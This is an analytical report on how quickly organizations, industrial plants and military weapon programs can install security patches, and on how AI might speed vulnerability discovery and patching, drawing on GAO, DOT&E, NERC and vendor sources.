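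Sinterhauf and colleagues write that full repair of Log4Shell took weeks. That can only be true of organizations that knew where every copy of the vulnerable library was. AI should help more with delays in finding those copies than with the kind of delay that let WannaCry spread, since software can search files for a library. Daniel Bechenea of the security company Pentest-Tools said in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* that AI can also match new patches to the machines that need them.

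### Why operators test first

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them one at a time. Chauvin cites the outage as a reminder that every upgrade carries a real risk of breaking something.

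The update was data for recognizing attacks, not a patch, and customers could not hold it back for testing. But it was automatic, immediate and sent to everyone at once, as a government in a hurry would want its patches to be. A trailing state that rushed a bad patch to all its air-defense radars could disable them even if its rival did nothing. AI-written patches make this more than a remote possibility, since about a fifth of the best agents' passing patches in Team Atlanta's test were wrong.

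A short trial would have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The outage is therefore a strong argument for releasing patches in stages over hours or days, but it does little to justify waiting months, unless the equipment has faults that appear only after long use or under rare conditions.

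Testing is only one of the delays. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout told ITPro that organizations that patch quickly have fewer unknown machines, wait for fewer approvals, and divide their networks well enough to limit the harm from a bad patch. All of this takes preparation before an emergency.

### Organizations with old software and few security staff

Murphy and Stone argue that much of the debate about AI and cyber defense assumes a defender like Google, which has expert staff and acts on new research. They contrast such companies with "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security specialists and install patches slowly. (A leading state has many of these too, so the term does not mean the same as a trailing state.)

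According to Murphy and Stone, weak defenses have often been a reasonable gamble. Attacks used to need skilled people at nearly every step, and vulnerable companies far outnumbered those people. The risk of arrest deterred some criminals, and the rest picked the targets that paid best. A company with little worth stealing could spend almost nothing on security and expect to be left alone. Murphy and Stone think AI removes this protection in two ways. It makes each attack cheaper, so less profitable targets become worth attacking, and it produces exploits sooner, so even the companies that patch fastest today may be too slow. They expect many organizations to invest only after an attack has done serious damage.

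The evidence for the first step is fairly good. The British survey found that few businesses had a two-week patching policy, only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had trained staff in security in the past year. It is harder to show that a shortage of attackers kept these companies safe. Some may have been attacked without noticing, and others may have had protections that the survey did not cover.

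Government agencies share some of these weaknesses. Murphy and Stone mention the theft of data from the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. An earlier study blamed the theft partly on "internal politics and bureaucracy". One breach is not enough to tell how common the problem is, but it shows that an agency can hold very sensitive data and still be badly run.

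The economic part of the argument applies less well to defense ministries and national grid operators. A foreign intelligence service does not need an attack to make money, and its officers rarely fear arrest. These targets were worth a skilled team's time long before AI, so they never had the protection that Murphy and Stone say is disappearing. Cheaper attacks change less for them than for small companies, though faster exploits threaten both.

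Their argument applies much better to the smaller bodies a state depends on, such as a town's water utility or a company that makes one part for a missile. A rival might once have ignored most of them because its hackers were busy elsewhere. If breaking into one takes five people a month, a force of 500 can break into 100 a month and has to choose its targets. With AI agents doing most of the work, the same force could try thousands at once, and many of those targets would be defending themselves for the first time.

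Governments can spend money before an attack, which Murphy and Stone's companies tend not to do. A ministry can fund repairs for utilities that could never justify the cost themselves, and it can order them to patch. The rush to patch after the early worms suggests that an order works quickly when patching has been delayed because it was a low priority. An order works much less well when a utility has one technician, no spare equipment for testing and no list of the machines it owns.

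## Field studies of industrial control systems

A water utility with one technician could probably update its office computers within days if the government ordered it to. The computers that run its pumps are harder to update, because installing a patch can mean stopping the pumps, and a faulty patch can cut off the town's water.

### How a plant is built

Engineers usually divide a plant's computers into levels, as shown in slides by Dragos (2026), which sells security monitoring to industrial plants. At the lowest level, sensors measure things like pressure and temperature, and actuators move valves and motors. One level up, controllers read the sensors many times a second and send commands to the actuators. Each controller runs the plant's own control program inside a runtime, which *ICSPatch* (2022) describes as privileged software that manages the program and handles its inputs and outputs.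 A vulnerability can be in the control program or in the runtime.

Separate safety controllers shut the process down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. Operators watch the process from stations on the level above, and engineers use workstations to change the controllers' programs. A buffer zone usually separates the plant from the office network. It contains jump servers, which people log in to before they can reach the plant, and often a server that distributes patches. Military bases use the same kinds of equipment for their own power and water.

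Many operator stations and engineering workstations run Windows, so they share the flaws of office computers. Control systems were once isolated and ran their makers' own software. They had moved to open designs over the previous decade, according to *Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?* (2013), a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### Why a patch waits

A boiler or chemical reactor may run for a year or more between planned outages, and stopping it early costs production. Power plants also have to consider the grid. The guidance in NERC's *CIP-007-6*, the patching rule for the North American power grid, notes that a utility may have to restrict or refuse changes during high demand or threatening weather. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the grid's reliability rules.)

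A plant often cannot start work on a patch as soon as it is released. If the flaw is in a controller's operating system, the operating system's maker writes the patch, but the control system vendor may have to approve it before the plant can assess it.

After patching industrial equipment, engineers have to check that it is still safe. In *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, written for the training organization SANS, Parsons argues that security staff therefore need to plan patches closely with the plant's engineers. If a patch slowed a safety controller's response by half a second, for example, a test that checks only whether the controller starts would miss the delay. Someone would have to simulate the dangerous condition and time the shutdown.

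Some devices can only be updated in person. If a utility has 400 of these at remote substations and two technicians who can each update two a day, the work takes 100 working days, however quickly the vendor wrote the patch. Other devices cannot be updated at all, or come from manufacturers that no longer exist.

*ICSPatch* proposes a way to locate a flaw in a control program and fix it without interrupting the process, so the plant would not have to wait for an outage. The plant would still have to test the fix, and a flaw in the runtime would normally still need a patch from the vendor.

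### One patch under the power-grid rule

CIP-007-6 requires a utility to evaluate newly released security patches at least once every 35 days, which mainly means checking whether it owns the affected product. Within 35 days of each evaluation, the utility must install each patch that applies, write a dated mitigation plan, or revise an existing plan. The plan states what the utility will do about the flaw and when.

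NERC's guidance sets no maximum length for a plan, and the deadline can be an event, such as the "next scheduled outage of at least two days duration". According to *Security Patch Management*, a summary by the regional regulator Texas RE, a senior manager or a delegate can approve an extension if the utility cannot meet its own deadline.

The dates below are invented, but the steps follow the rule and its guidance. The patch fixes a flaw in the operating system of a power-plant controller.

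| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | 0 | The operating system's maker publishes an advisory and a patch. |
| April 11 | 40 | The plant's long spring outage ends. |
| April 13 | 42 | The control system vendor finishes testing and approves the patch. |
| May 15 | 74 | The utility, which last evaluated patches on April 10, finds that this one applies. |
| June 19 | 109 | The utility adopts a plan to block an unneeded connection now and install the patch at the next outage of at least two days. |
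| October 10 | 222 | The plant has a one-day outage, which is too short. |
| April 12 | 406 | The next spring outage begins, and engineers install the patch and retest the controller. |

The vendor took 42 days to approve the patch, the utility took 67 days to evaluate it and draft a plan under the two deadlines, and engineers then waited 297 days for an outage to install it. If AI had evaluated the patch and drafted the plan in an hour, the utility could have blocked the connection two months earlier, but engineers would still have installed the patch on April 12.

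Faster testing by the vendor could have helped much more. If the vendor had approved the patch in two weeks, the plant could have installed it a year earlier, during the first spring outage. When a plant has one long outage a year, cutting preparation by 40 days lets it install about one patch in nine a year sooner and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is still 40 days per patch, so AI that speeds up testing is worth having even where outages are rare.

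### Why a compliant utility can still be vulnerable

The utility in this example obeyed the rule for all 406 days. For the first 109 it had done nothing about the flaw.

The rule gives a utility up to 70 days to act after the source it monitors releases a patch. In 2025, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a public exploit was 24 days, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, an article on Dragos's annual findings. That median can only cover flaws that got a public exploit, but for those flaws, a utility that takes the full 70 days will usually act too late.

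A mitigation plan can also leave the flaw in place permanently. Under NERC's guidance, a plan that lists only steps the utility has already taken counts as complete once it is written down. NERC describes the main aim as knowing about vulnerabilities and managing them in time, and it does not require utilities to install every patch. This policy is reasonable where the patch poses a greater risk to the power supply than the flaw does, but it means that compliance records cannot show how many flaws remain.

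*Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), a guide from ReliabilityFirst, another regional regulator, points out that the patching requirement covers only flaws a utility learns about through a patch. A utility does not have to look for patches for a device whose maker no longer exists. The rule also exempts nuclear plant systems covered by the nuclear regulator's cybersecurity plans.

NERC's 35-day patching deadlines apply only to systems with a high or medium impact rating, and most of the grid's computer systems are rated low. A coordinated attack on many small sites could still do serious harm. In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves NERC's rules, adopted stronger login protections for low-impact systems with this kind of attack in mind (FERC 2026), but it did not extend the patching deadlines to them.

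A critic writing on the industry site Energy Central doubts that utilities need to check every 35 days for patches to every version of every product they own, and would rather they focus on the riskiest flaws. AI could do much of the checking for patches, which would free staff to test and install them.

CIP-007-6 is still the version in force for most utilities, but FERC approved a successor in March 2026. The order took effect on May 26, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Utilities can adopt the new version starting six months after that date, and it becomes mandatory in 2028. It probably won't speed up patching, since NERC's *CIP-007-7* (2023), a late draft of the successor, kept both 35-day periods and the open-ended plans.

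The successor does change the treatment of old devices that cannot meet certain other requirements, such as closing unneeded network connections. Utilities currently need approval for an exception, but under the new wording they can decide for themselves that a device is incapable and choose another protection. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC objected that this would hide the exceptions from regulators. It ordered NERC to set criteria, require utilities to report their use of the exception, and send FERC an annual report with combined, anonymous figures. Those figures could give a better idea of how much grid equipment is too limited to protect in the usual way.

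### Patching that researchers have observed

Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, followed more than 100,000 control devices reachable from the internet. Fewer than 30 percent had moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. Wang and colleagues attribute slow patching in this field to owners who wait for scheduled outages.

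That is slow, but not much slower than some estimates for ordinary computers. In Lohn and Jackson's deployment curve, 34 percent of machines are patched 60 days after a patch comes out. Patches for the Windows programs that Nappa and colleagues studied reached half of vulnerable computers in 45 days. The comparison is rough, partly because Wang and colleagues counted from disclosure, when some devices may not have had a patch yet.

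Devices on the open internet are also not representative of controllers deep inside a power station. Some belong to owners who pay little attention to security, which would make patching look slower than it is elsewhere. Others may control something small that is easy to shut down, which would make patching look faster. The 60-day figure also doesn't show whether the remaining devices took three months or ten years to patch, which matters more to a state under threat. The study is now nine years old, so it is more useful as history than as an estimate of patching speed in 2026.

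*Online Discoverability and Vulnerabilities of ICS/SCADA Devices in the Netherlands* (2020) reports on 989 control devices that researchers found online. They compared each device's maker, service and software version with two public lists of vulnerabilities, and matched 63 devices, or 6 percent. All 63 had at least one high-severity flaw, and the paper describes them as surprisingly easy to patch.

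The 6 percent figure does not contradict Wang and colleagues' findings, because the Dutch researchers counted all the devices they found, including those with no published flaw, while Wang and colleagues measured how owners responded after a disclosure. The Dutch method can also miss a vulnerable device if its version number is hidden or nobody has published its flaws. If AI finds many new flaws in the same controllers, the share of vulnerable devices could rise sharply even if owners became no more careless.

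### Advisories without a patch

Most newer figures on control systems come from companies that sell security products. They cover published flaws and how many of them matter, but not how long plants take to install patches.

The number of reported control-system flaws has grown. The security vendor Forescout (2026) counted 67 CISA advisories covering 103 flaws in 2011, and 508 covering 2,155 in 2025. Part of the growth may come from more people looking for flaws, and AI will probably add to it.

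Many advisories come without a patch. *Launched* (2026), Dragos' summary of its annual report, reports that 25 percent of the advisories the company studied in 2025 had neither a patch nor any other advice for reducing the risk. The share without a patch could be higher, because some of the other advisories may have offered only advice. Dragos says it had to supply its own protective measures for 52 percent of advisories. It sells that kind of help, so it has a reason to stress how little vendors provide.

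Dragos reports that it told vendors about several flaws that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere. AI could shorten that delay if the vendor used it to develop patches faster. A plant that tried to write its own patch would need access to the controller's software, and the controller would have to accept a file not issued by its maker.

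Some advisories also give the wrong severity score. Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management* and the company's slides report that 15 percent of flaws had an incorrect score, but a Dragos press release (2026) gives 25 percent. The company's publications also differ slightly on the share of advisories that offered no help (25 or 26 percent) and of flaws that needed immediate action (2 or 3 percent). According to the slides, 64 percent of the wrong scores were too low. If the 15 percent figure is right, about one flaw in ten was more serious than its published score suggested, and a plant that ranked its patches by score could have postponed some important ones until the next year.

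### Flaws that give an intruder little

Dragos sorts flaws by how urgently owners need to deal with them. In 2025 it put 71 percent in a middle group that can wait until the next maintenance period or until another protection is in place, and 27 percent in a group where even a complete fix would barely reduce risk. The rest needed immediate action. If the same shares held for the 2,155 flaws in CISA's advisories, about 40 to 65 of them would have been that urgent. Those would be spread across all makers and industries, so a single plant would own only some of the affected products.

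A patch can add almost no protection when an intruder has an easier way to attack. Modbus, a common communication protocol for plant equipment, has no built-in way to check who sent a command. If the valve controller in the earlier example uses Modbus, an intruder who can reach the controller can open the valve by sending the normal command. Fixing the flaw would not prevent this attack because the intruder does not need to send the overlong message that exploits it.

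The patch would still make some attacks harder. Without it, an intruder might exploit the flaw to change the controller's software, show operators false readings, or make the damage persist after a restart. A flaw in a safety controller is even more serious, because the safety system may be what stops a bad command from causing an explosion.

Attackers have also used few of these flaws. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) counted 2,203 control-system flaws with high or critical scores from 2024 and 2025, and found confirmed use in attacks for only 29 (1.3 percent). Dragos puts the share of flaws in active use at about 4 percent for 2025. Both figures support ranking patches by risk.

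These studies are weaker evidence about a war, because they miss any exploits that states are saving for wartime, as well as attacks that nobody noticed. Dragos found adequate monitoring of the plant network in only 46 percent of its assessments, though its customers may not be typical. The classification also depends on attackers continuing to choose familiar methods. If AI makes it easy to combine several minor flaws, some of the 27 percent may matter.

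### Knowing how the plant works

An attacker who opens a valve at a plant may only trigger an alarm. To cause physical damage, the attacker has to know what the valve does, when opening it would be dangerous, and how the operators and safety system will respond. These details differ from plant to plant, and the need to learn them protects some plants whose software has many old flaws.

Recent intrusions suggest that attackers are trying to learn how industrial control systems work. Dragos observed a group it calls Voltzite, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon, using engineering workstations to copy configuration files and alarm data. The group was investigating what would make a process shut down. Between March and July 2025, another group, Kamacite, scanned US operator stations, motor drives, meters and communication gateways in a way that would let it work out how they fit together. Dragos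 links Kamacite to the 2015 and 2016 power cuts in Ukraine.

The need for detailed knowledge of a plant slows down an attacker who starts from nothing. It offers much less protection against a rival state that has spent years collecting plant diagrams and would still have them after the controller was patched. Causing a blackout may also require less knowledge than destroying a turbine, because an attacker who triggers the plant's own protections can make it shut down.

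AI may reduce the expertise that attackers need. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports on tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use. Security experts interviewed by Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, said that the need for specialist knowledge had often put hackers off such targets and that AI was rapidly lowering this barrier. They expected AI to help defenders too. A successful test on a controller shows that AI can help with the software, but not that it could predict how a particular chemical plant would behave, especially without the plant's drawings. However, a state that had stolen the drawings could give them to the AI.

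### Which patches are worth an outage

In 73 percent of the intrusions Dragos has investigated, attackers exploited the plant's jump servers or VPNs, which let staff connect from outside, or reused passwords on them. One group exploited flaws in a widely used VPN product within 48 hours of their disclosure, so a 35-day evaluation cycle would have been far too slow.

About 22 percent of advisories in Dragos's data concern this border between plant and office, and 73 percent concern equipment deeper inside the plant. Staff can usually restart a VPN server without stopping the process. A trailing state could therefore patch many of the machines that attackers reach first, and do so almost as fast as it patches office computers. It would also have to replace stolen passwords, because a patch does not stop someone who logs in with a valid one.

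Removing devices from the open internet may matter more than patching them, and owners can do it immediately, whereas a patch may have to wait. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Iranian-linked hackers compromised at least 75 controllers made by Unitronics, at least 34 of them in the US water sector. Dragos describes the targets as easy to access. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), a post by a security consultancy, cites a count of 134,000 control-system hosts on the internet and argues that attacks in 2026 suggest that reachable devices are a bigger problem than unpatched ones.

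Controllers deep in the plant still need patches where an exploit would let an attacker defeat a safety system or disable many machines at once. In an emergency, a government could bring planned outages forward. If 60 power plants each need two days offline and the grid can spare three at a time, engineers could patch them all in 40 days. Waiting for each plant's annual outage could take up to a year. The faster schedule would require approved patches and enough trained people, and the grid might not be able to spare any plants during a cold winter.

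Extra outages do not help secure a controller that has no patch. Lee (2026), writing for the network equipment maker Cisco in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, expects AI to keep finding flaws that are effectively impossible to patch. Lee recommends isolating the affected equipment and filtering its traffic. Owners could also replace the controller, but a new one needs much of the same engineering work and safety testing as a patch, and a manufacturer has to build it first.

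## Audits and tests of weapons platforms

Warships can use industrial control systems to run their engines and put out fires, so they share some of a chemical plant's patching problems. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that program offices, the teams that develop and buy weapons, might not know which controllers were inside their weapons. A ship also has radars, radios and missiles that must work together in combat, and its crew may need them at any time.

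### Why a small fix needs a large test

In an office, a patch for the message-decoding library goes to ordinary computers that run much the same software. On the warship, the library is part of the radar console's embedded software, which is written for one device and often for one kind of processor. Programmers may have to rebuild the whole program with the new length check, fit it into the console's memory and confirm that every task still finishes on time. If the radar reports a missile's position a fraction of a second late, the ship may aim at the wrong place.

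GAO observed that changing one component of a weapon can affect others, and that a patch problem that would inconvenience email users could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile. Testers therefore have to check the radar, the combat system and the weapons together. For an aircraft, an airworthiness authority must also accept that the changed software is safe to fly. Software that could affect a nuclear weapon needs a further safety review to make sure a fault cannot accidentally arm or launch the weapon. Both reviews are separate from the authorization to operate, which concerns security.

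Several versions of a weapon are often in service at once. For example, the AN/SLQ-32(V)6, which detects and tracks hostile missiles and radars for US Navy ships, comes in three variants for two classes of destroyer and one class of aircraft carrier. Each variant has its own hardware and software, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). (DOT&E, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees realistic testing of US weapons.) A flaw in code common to all three could need three separately tested patches. The Navy planned to test the main destroyer variant aboard the USS Mason in fiscal 2025, but bad weather and problems aboard the ship prevented the test, and AI could not have sped it up.

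The contractor may own the source code, or the government may never have bought the right to change it. In either case, the military cannot simply have its own AI patch the code and then install the result. Ownership also restricts testing. GAO describes a weapon that relied on its contractor's corporate networks, which the military's testers were not allowed to attack.

### Following a fix through the F-35 program

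DOT&E publishes enough dates for the F-35 fighter to show how long a fix could take. The example here uses real dates and an invented flaw. Suppose a tester finds the message flaw in the F-35's radio software in December 2021, and the developers add the length check to the next planned release, 30R08.

That release made its first developmental flight, a test of whether the software works at all, the same month. Operational testers, who judge whether it works in realistic combat, first flew an early version in March 2022. The program planned to send 30R08 to squadrons in March 2023 but missed that date. In February 2024, the operational testers stopped work because of critical faults and unstable software. They resumed limited testing in October 2024 and spent most of the next year helping the developers find faults in interim versions. Full operational testing began at a large exercise in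 September 2025.

At the end of that month, 45 months after the first flight, squadrons still did not have 30R08, so the two-line fix would not have reached any aircraft outside the test fleet.

After the release, mechanics would have to load the software onto jets at bases around the world and on ships at sea. The US services had received 812 F-35s by then, some with an older set of onboard computers and some with a newer one. 30R08 runs only on the older set. The manufacturer had delivered 158 jets with the newer set, which needs its own software, and DOT&E did not expect any version of that software to be ready for full operational testing before 40R03. If both kinds of jet had the flaw, some of the newest could be among the last to get the fix.

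This example shows how long a fix can wait when it is part of a planned release. It does not show how long F-35 patches usually take, because 30R08 also contains new combat functions. A security patch alone would need less testing, and the program could issue an urgent one separately.

Delays can come from vendors as well as deployers. In this example, most of the 45 months went into getting the software to work, which counts as patch development. The program had planned three versions of 30R08 before release and needed at least 13. In fiscal 2025, operational testers filed 17 fault reports, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier releases.

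AI could help with such faults by writing better code and by checking after every change that the old functions still work. The 13 versions took about three and a half months each. At that pace, the planned three would have taken about 10 months. AI might therefore save much more time on the F-35 than on the valve controller, where the main delay was the wait for an outage.

The program would still need aircraft, pilots and a place to fly. It has to plan and pay for about 12 test jets to have eight ready for a mission, and it has struggled to do so. A simulator can replace some flights, but DOT&E did not expect approval to use the 30R08 simulator for operational tests until fiscal 2027.

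### What GAO found in 2018

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 GAO review, reports that officials of one program said they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months because the weapon was so complex. In a separate case, testers found that a program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier test, and they used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system.

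Each finding comes from a single case, and GAO does not name the weapons. Its auditors read reports of tests from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed staff at nine program offices, chosen to cover different services and kinds of weapon rather than to form a statistically representative sample. They concentrated on weapons still in development, whose makers might fix a flaw before delivery. The findings show that such delays happened, but not how common they were.

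The two cases also had different causes. The first program needed months because its tests took that long. The second had a solution for its vulnerabilities but had not implemented it, which officials blamed on contractor error. A government that feared an attack could correct such an oversight much faster than it could shorten a complex test. AI could help find these oversights by repeating old attacks after each update and reporting the ones that still worked.

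Testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly every major weapon program they examined in those years. One two-person team got into a weapon's systems within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that these times had little meaning because a determined attacker could spend months trying to get in. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software with the default password still in place. Changing a password is usually much easier than installing a patch, so a trailing state with similar weapons could remove some of its weaknesses quickly.

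The tests probably missed many flaws. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and left out specialized components such as industrial controllers.

Slow patching is a longstanding complaint. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that tests of more than 40 systems in fiscal 2014 found weak passwords and software that was out of date or badly installed. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report* describes persistent patching problems in the fiscal 2017 results.

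### Progress since then

The rules have changed since the 2018 findings. Congress ordered the Pentagon to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of each major weapon by the end of 2019. The Pentagon now requires cybersecurity testing during the development of all its systems, according to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.) A budget document republished by HigherGov describes a program meant to examine groups of connected weapons and help deliver "fixes at mission-relevant speeds", a goal that doesn't specify a number of days.

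Later test results are better than GAO's, but they are hard to compare. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to keep working under attack. Over the previous nine years, it judged 40 of 132 survivable, or 30 percent. If the true rate were still 30 percent, at least 6 of 12 systems would pass by chance about one time in eight. The mix of systems also changes from year to year, and survivability covers physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. DOT&E said the other six systems fell short, two of them only partly, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities.

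A new version of a system does not always resist attack better than the old one. DOT&E found that an updated version of the Army's command post software did no better than the previous version against attackers without authorized access.

The F-35 program has fixed many cyber weaknesses since 2018, but DOT&E reports that tests in fiscal 2025 found more. The program scheduled nine cyber tests for that year but ran three, mainly because the test team had lost many members, but also because money went to other priorities. The aircraft available for these tests were permanently grounded but in use for software development, which limited how roughly testers could treat them. The program has since set aside a retired test jet for cyber tests. AI could do some of the missing testers' work, but it would need access to the same jet.

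Bertuca reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (January 2025) that the Pentagon's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new threats, including cyberattacks.

GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers 24 Pentagon business programs and no weapons. Two programs had no cybersecurity strategy, and four had no plan for zero trust, a design that checks each request for access on the assumption that intruders are already inside the network. These gaps are only indirect evidence about weapons, but they are relevant because business software should be easier to secure than a fighter jet.

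### The Pentagon's warnings in 2026

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defense, said in September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades. He told operators that they could no longer defer patches, according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). He also said that attackers can use AI to chain together flaws that look insignificant on their own. If he is right, the common practice of patching only critical flaws protects weapons less than it used to.

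Stanton was talking about networks. In *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, Bernstein (2026) reported on December 3 that defense leaders were working to secure legacy hardware as part of a wider push to make systems withstand cyber threats. (Operational technology covers computers that run physical equipment, including industrial control systems.) The fact that this was still a new focus eight years after GAO's review suggests that plenty of old equipment remains vulnerable, though it doesn't show how much.

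Stanton supports using AI for defense but will not run an AI agent on a network whose operators do not understand what the agent is doing. He gave the example of an infantryman who depends on a radio at the far end of the network. If an agent changed a setting and cut the connection, the soldier could lose contact during a firefight. He suggested that digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real systems, could predict such effects beforehand. Until operators trust those predictions, someone has to review the agent's changes, which limits how fast the defense can respond.

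Standard equipment would make the reviews easier. In November, Stanton said the military could not move as fast as it needs to without a standard network design (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). The same reasoning applies to weapons. If the AN/SLQ-32(V)6 came in one variant instead of three, the Navy could test a patch once. But standardizing ships already in service means replacing hardware, which takes far longer than patching them.

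### Can an attacker reach the weapon?

Some program officials told GAO that their weapons were safer than other systems because they usually had no direct internet connection. One test GAO reviewed gives this view some support. The weapon kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access, who could include someone touring a ship. A rival state would need an agent or accomplice to exploit such a weakness, and probably could not do so on hundreds of ships at once.

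Radio is a more worrying route of attack because weapons need radio and radar receivers to work. GAO listed both as possible ways in. DOT&E reported that in the military's own assessments in fiscal 2023, relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. Two years later, its assessment program was studying how attackers could exploit transponders, which identify aircraft, and the data links that connect aircraft. Disconnecting a ship from the internet would not stop these attacks, and its crew could not turn off the radios for long during a war.

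Attackers can also reach a weapon through the equipment that supports it. The F-35 depends on a logistics system to manage its maintenance, and DOT&E has asked for deeper cyber tests of that system and its replacement. Testers have also examined how suppliers refurbish the parts that mechanics swap in and out of the jet. A tampered part could carry malicious code onto an aircraft that never connects to the internet.

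Unusual hardware gives better protection, at least for a while, because someone who has never seen a particular radar console cannot easily find its flaws or test an exploit, even with capable AI. But many weapons also contain commercial and open-source software, which anyone can study. A rival may obtain the rest by stealing the code, or by buying or capturing a weapon. The attacker may not need much skill, either. In some of the tests GAO reviewed, merely scanning a weapon, a basic step, made parts of it shut down.

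These obstacles, like the need to know how a plant works, do much less to stop a rival that has studied the same ships for years than to stop a newcomer. The public tests do not show what such a rival could do, because the testers seldom imitated an attacker that patient. DOT&E reported in its review of fiscal 2022 that shortages of money and people limited the Pentagon's ability to imitate hostile states.

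### Faster updates

Newer programs provide the strongest evidence that weapons need not wait years for software updates. Navy technology leaders described over-the-air updates to radar and weapons at sea but gave no delivery times. A few other programs have published dates or schedules.

| Software | Published time |
|---|---|
| F-35, releases 30R06 and 30R07 | 13 months each from first test flight to squadrons |
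| F-35, release 30R08 | More than 45 months, and not yet with squadrons in September 2025 |
| Navy integrated combat system | A planned update and certification every six months |
| Joint command-and-control software (GCCS-J) | Four maintenance releases in fiscal 2025 |

Under the Navy's planned six-month release cycle, a finished fix would wait three months on average and six at most, much less than if it had to wait for a maintenance period that comes every few years. That schedule could slip, though. The F-35 program fell more than two years behind its plan for 30R08.

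GCCS-J is the most encouraging case in the table, but it is server software rather than a weapon. It gives commanders a shared map of friendly and enemy forces. Its developers maintain a pace of four releases a year by doing some of the operational testing before release and the rest after the software is in use. Each site decides when to upgrade, so some headquarters may not have the latest release. The Pentagon also postponed the program's cyber tests because the headquarters chosen for them was not available.

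Militaries can also update aircraft before testing the new software. The Navy has put five successive software versions into service on the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, without operational tests of how well or how reliably the drone works with them. DOT&E says the effect of the changes on one of the drone's main missions is unknown. The months of testing in GAO's account are therefore partly a choice. A government that expected an attack could skip that testing and accept that an update might make the drone worse at finding ships.

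That gamble makes more sense for a surveillance drone, which has no crew, than for a fighter or a nuclear missile. Releasing the update in stages, as CrowdStrike could have done, would reduce the risk. If 5 of 50 air-defense batteries received a faulty patch, the country would temporarily lose a tenth of them, while the other 45 would stay vulnerable a little longer.

Better simulators could shorten testing. The Army's new air-defense system links radars and launchers through software that the Army updates in small steps. But its latest operational tests started late, and DOT&E's assessment was also delayed, because the simulation tools could not yet produce a realistic enough attack. AI might help build such tools, but someone has to compare the simulations with real flights before trusting them.

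The fastest fixes happen on ordinary military networks. In joint exercises in fiscal 2025, friendly hackers found vulnerabilities and shared them with the defenders, who fixed some almost immediately. DOT&E says several major commands have held such exercises. A trailing state could probably do the same for the networks around its weapons. This would block some routes to a ship or aircraft before anyone patched the weapon itself.

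Weapons designed to be secure from the start would need fewer patches, and engineers can now prove mathematically that some aircraft software is free of certain kinds of flaws. Older weapons were rarely designed this way. GAO concluded in 2018 that the Pentagon probably had a generation of systems built without enough attention to cybersecurity, and that adding protection later is harder and more expensive. Connecting a secure new weapon to one of these older systems can put the new weapon at risk.

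### Power and water on military bases

An attacker who stops the fuel pumps at an air base can ground its fighters without touching their software. *How to best protect military industrial control systems from cyberattacks* (Walsh, 2019) reports that the industrial control systems that run power, water and buildings on US military bases are increasingly vulnerable to cyberattacks. According to GAO, a weapon with no network connection of its own may still connect to an electrical system that is on the public internet.

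Some of these systems should be easier to patch than a civilian plant. A commander can order a shutdown without losing customers, and a base with backup generators can keep its radar running while engineers update the main power controls. But some bases may buy electricity from a civilian utility, whose controllers the commander cannot patch. If an attack cut off that supply, the base would depend on its generators and their fuel.

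Congress told the Pentagon in 2016 to plan an evaluation of cyber vulnerabilities in its critical infrastructure. The work continues a decade later, and DOT&E's plans for fiscal 2026 included assessing the Space Force's defenses for industrial control systems. None of this shows how long base equipment takes to patch. The best available guide is Wang and colleagues' study of slow patching on internet-connected controllers.

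### What classification hides

The most useful numbers would be the dates each weapon received each patch and the share of ships and aircraft still running vulnerable software. The Pentagon has good reason to keep these secret, since an enemy could use them to choose which weapons to attack first. GAO left out the weapons' names and kept some examples deliberately vague, though it offered Congress a classified briefing. DOT&E put further findings and recommendations on missile defense in a classified report. It did the same with its assessment of the cyber defenses of the Navy's newest jamming pods, although it reported publicly that the pods are not reliable enough.

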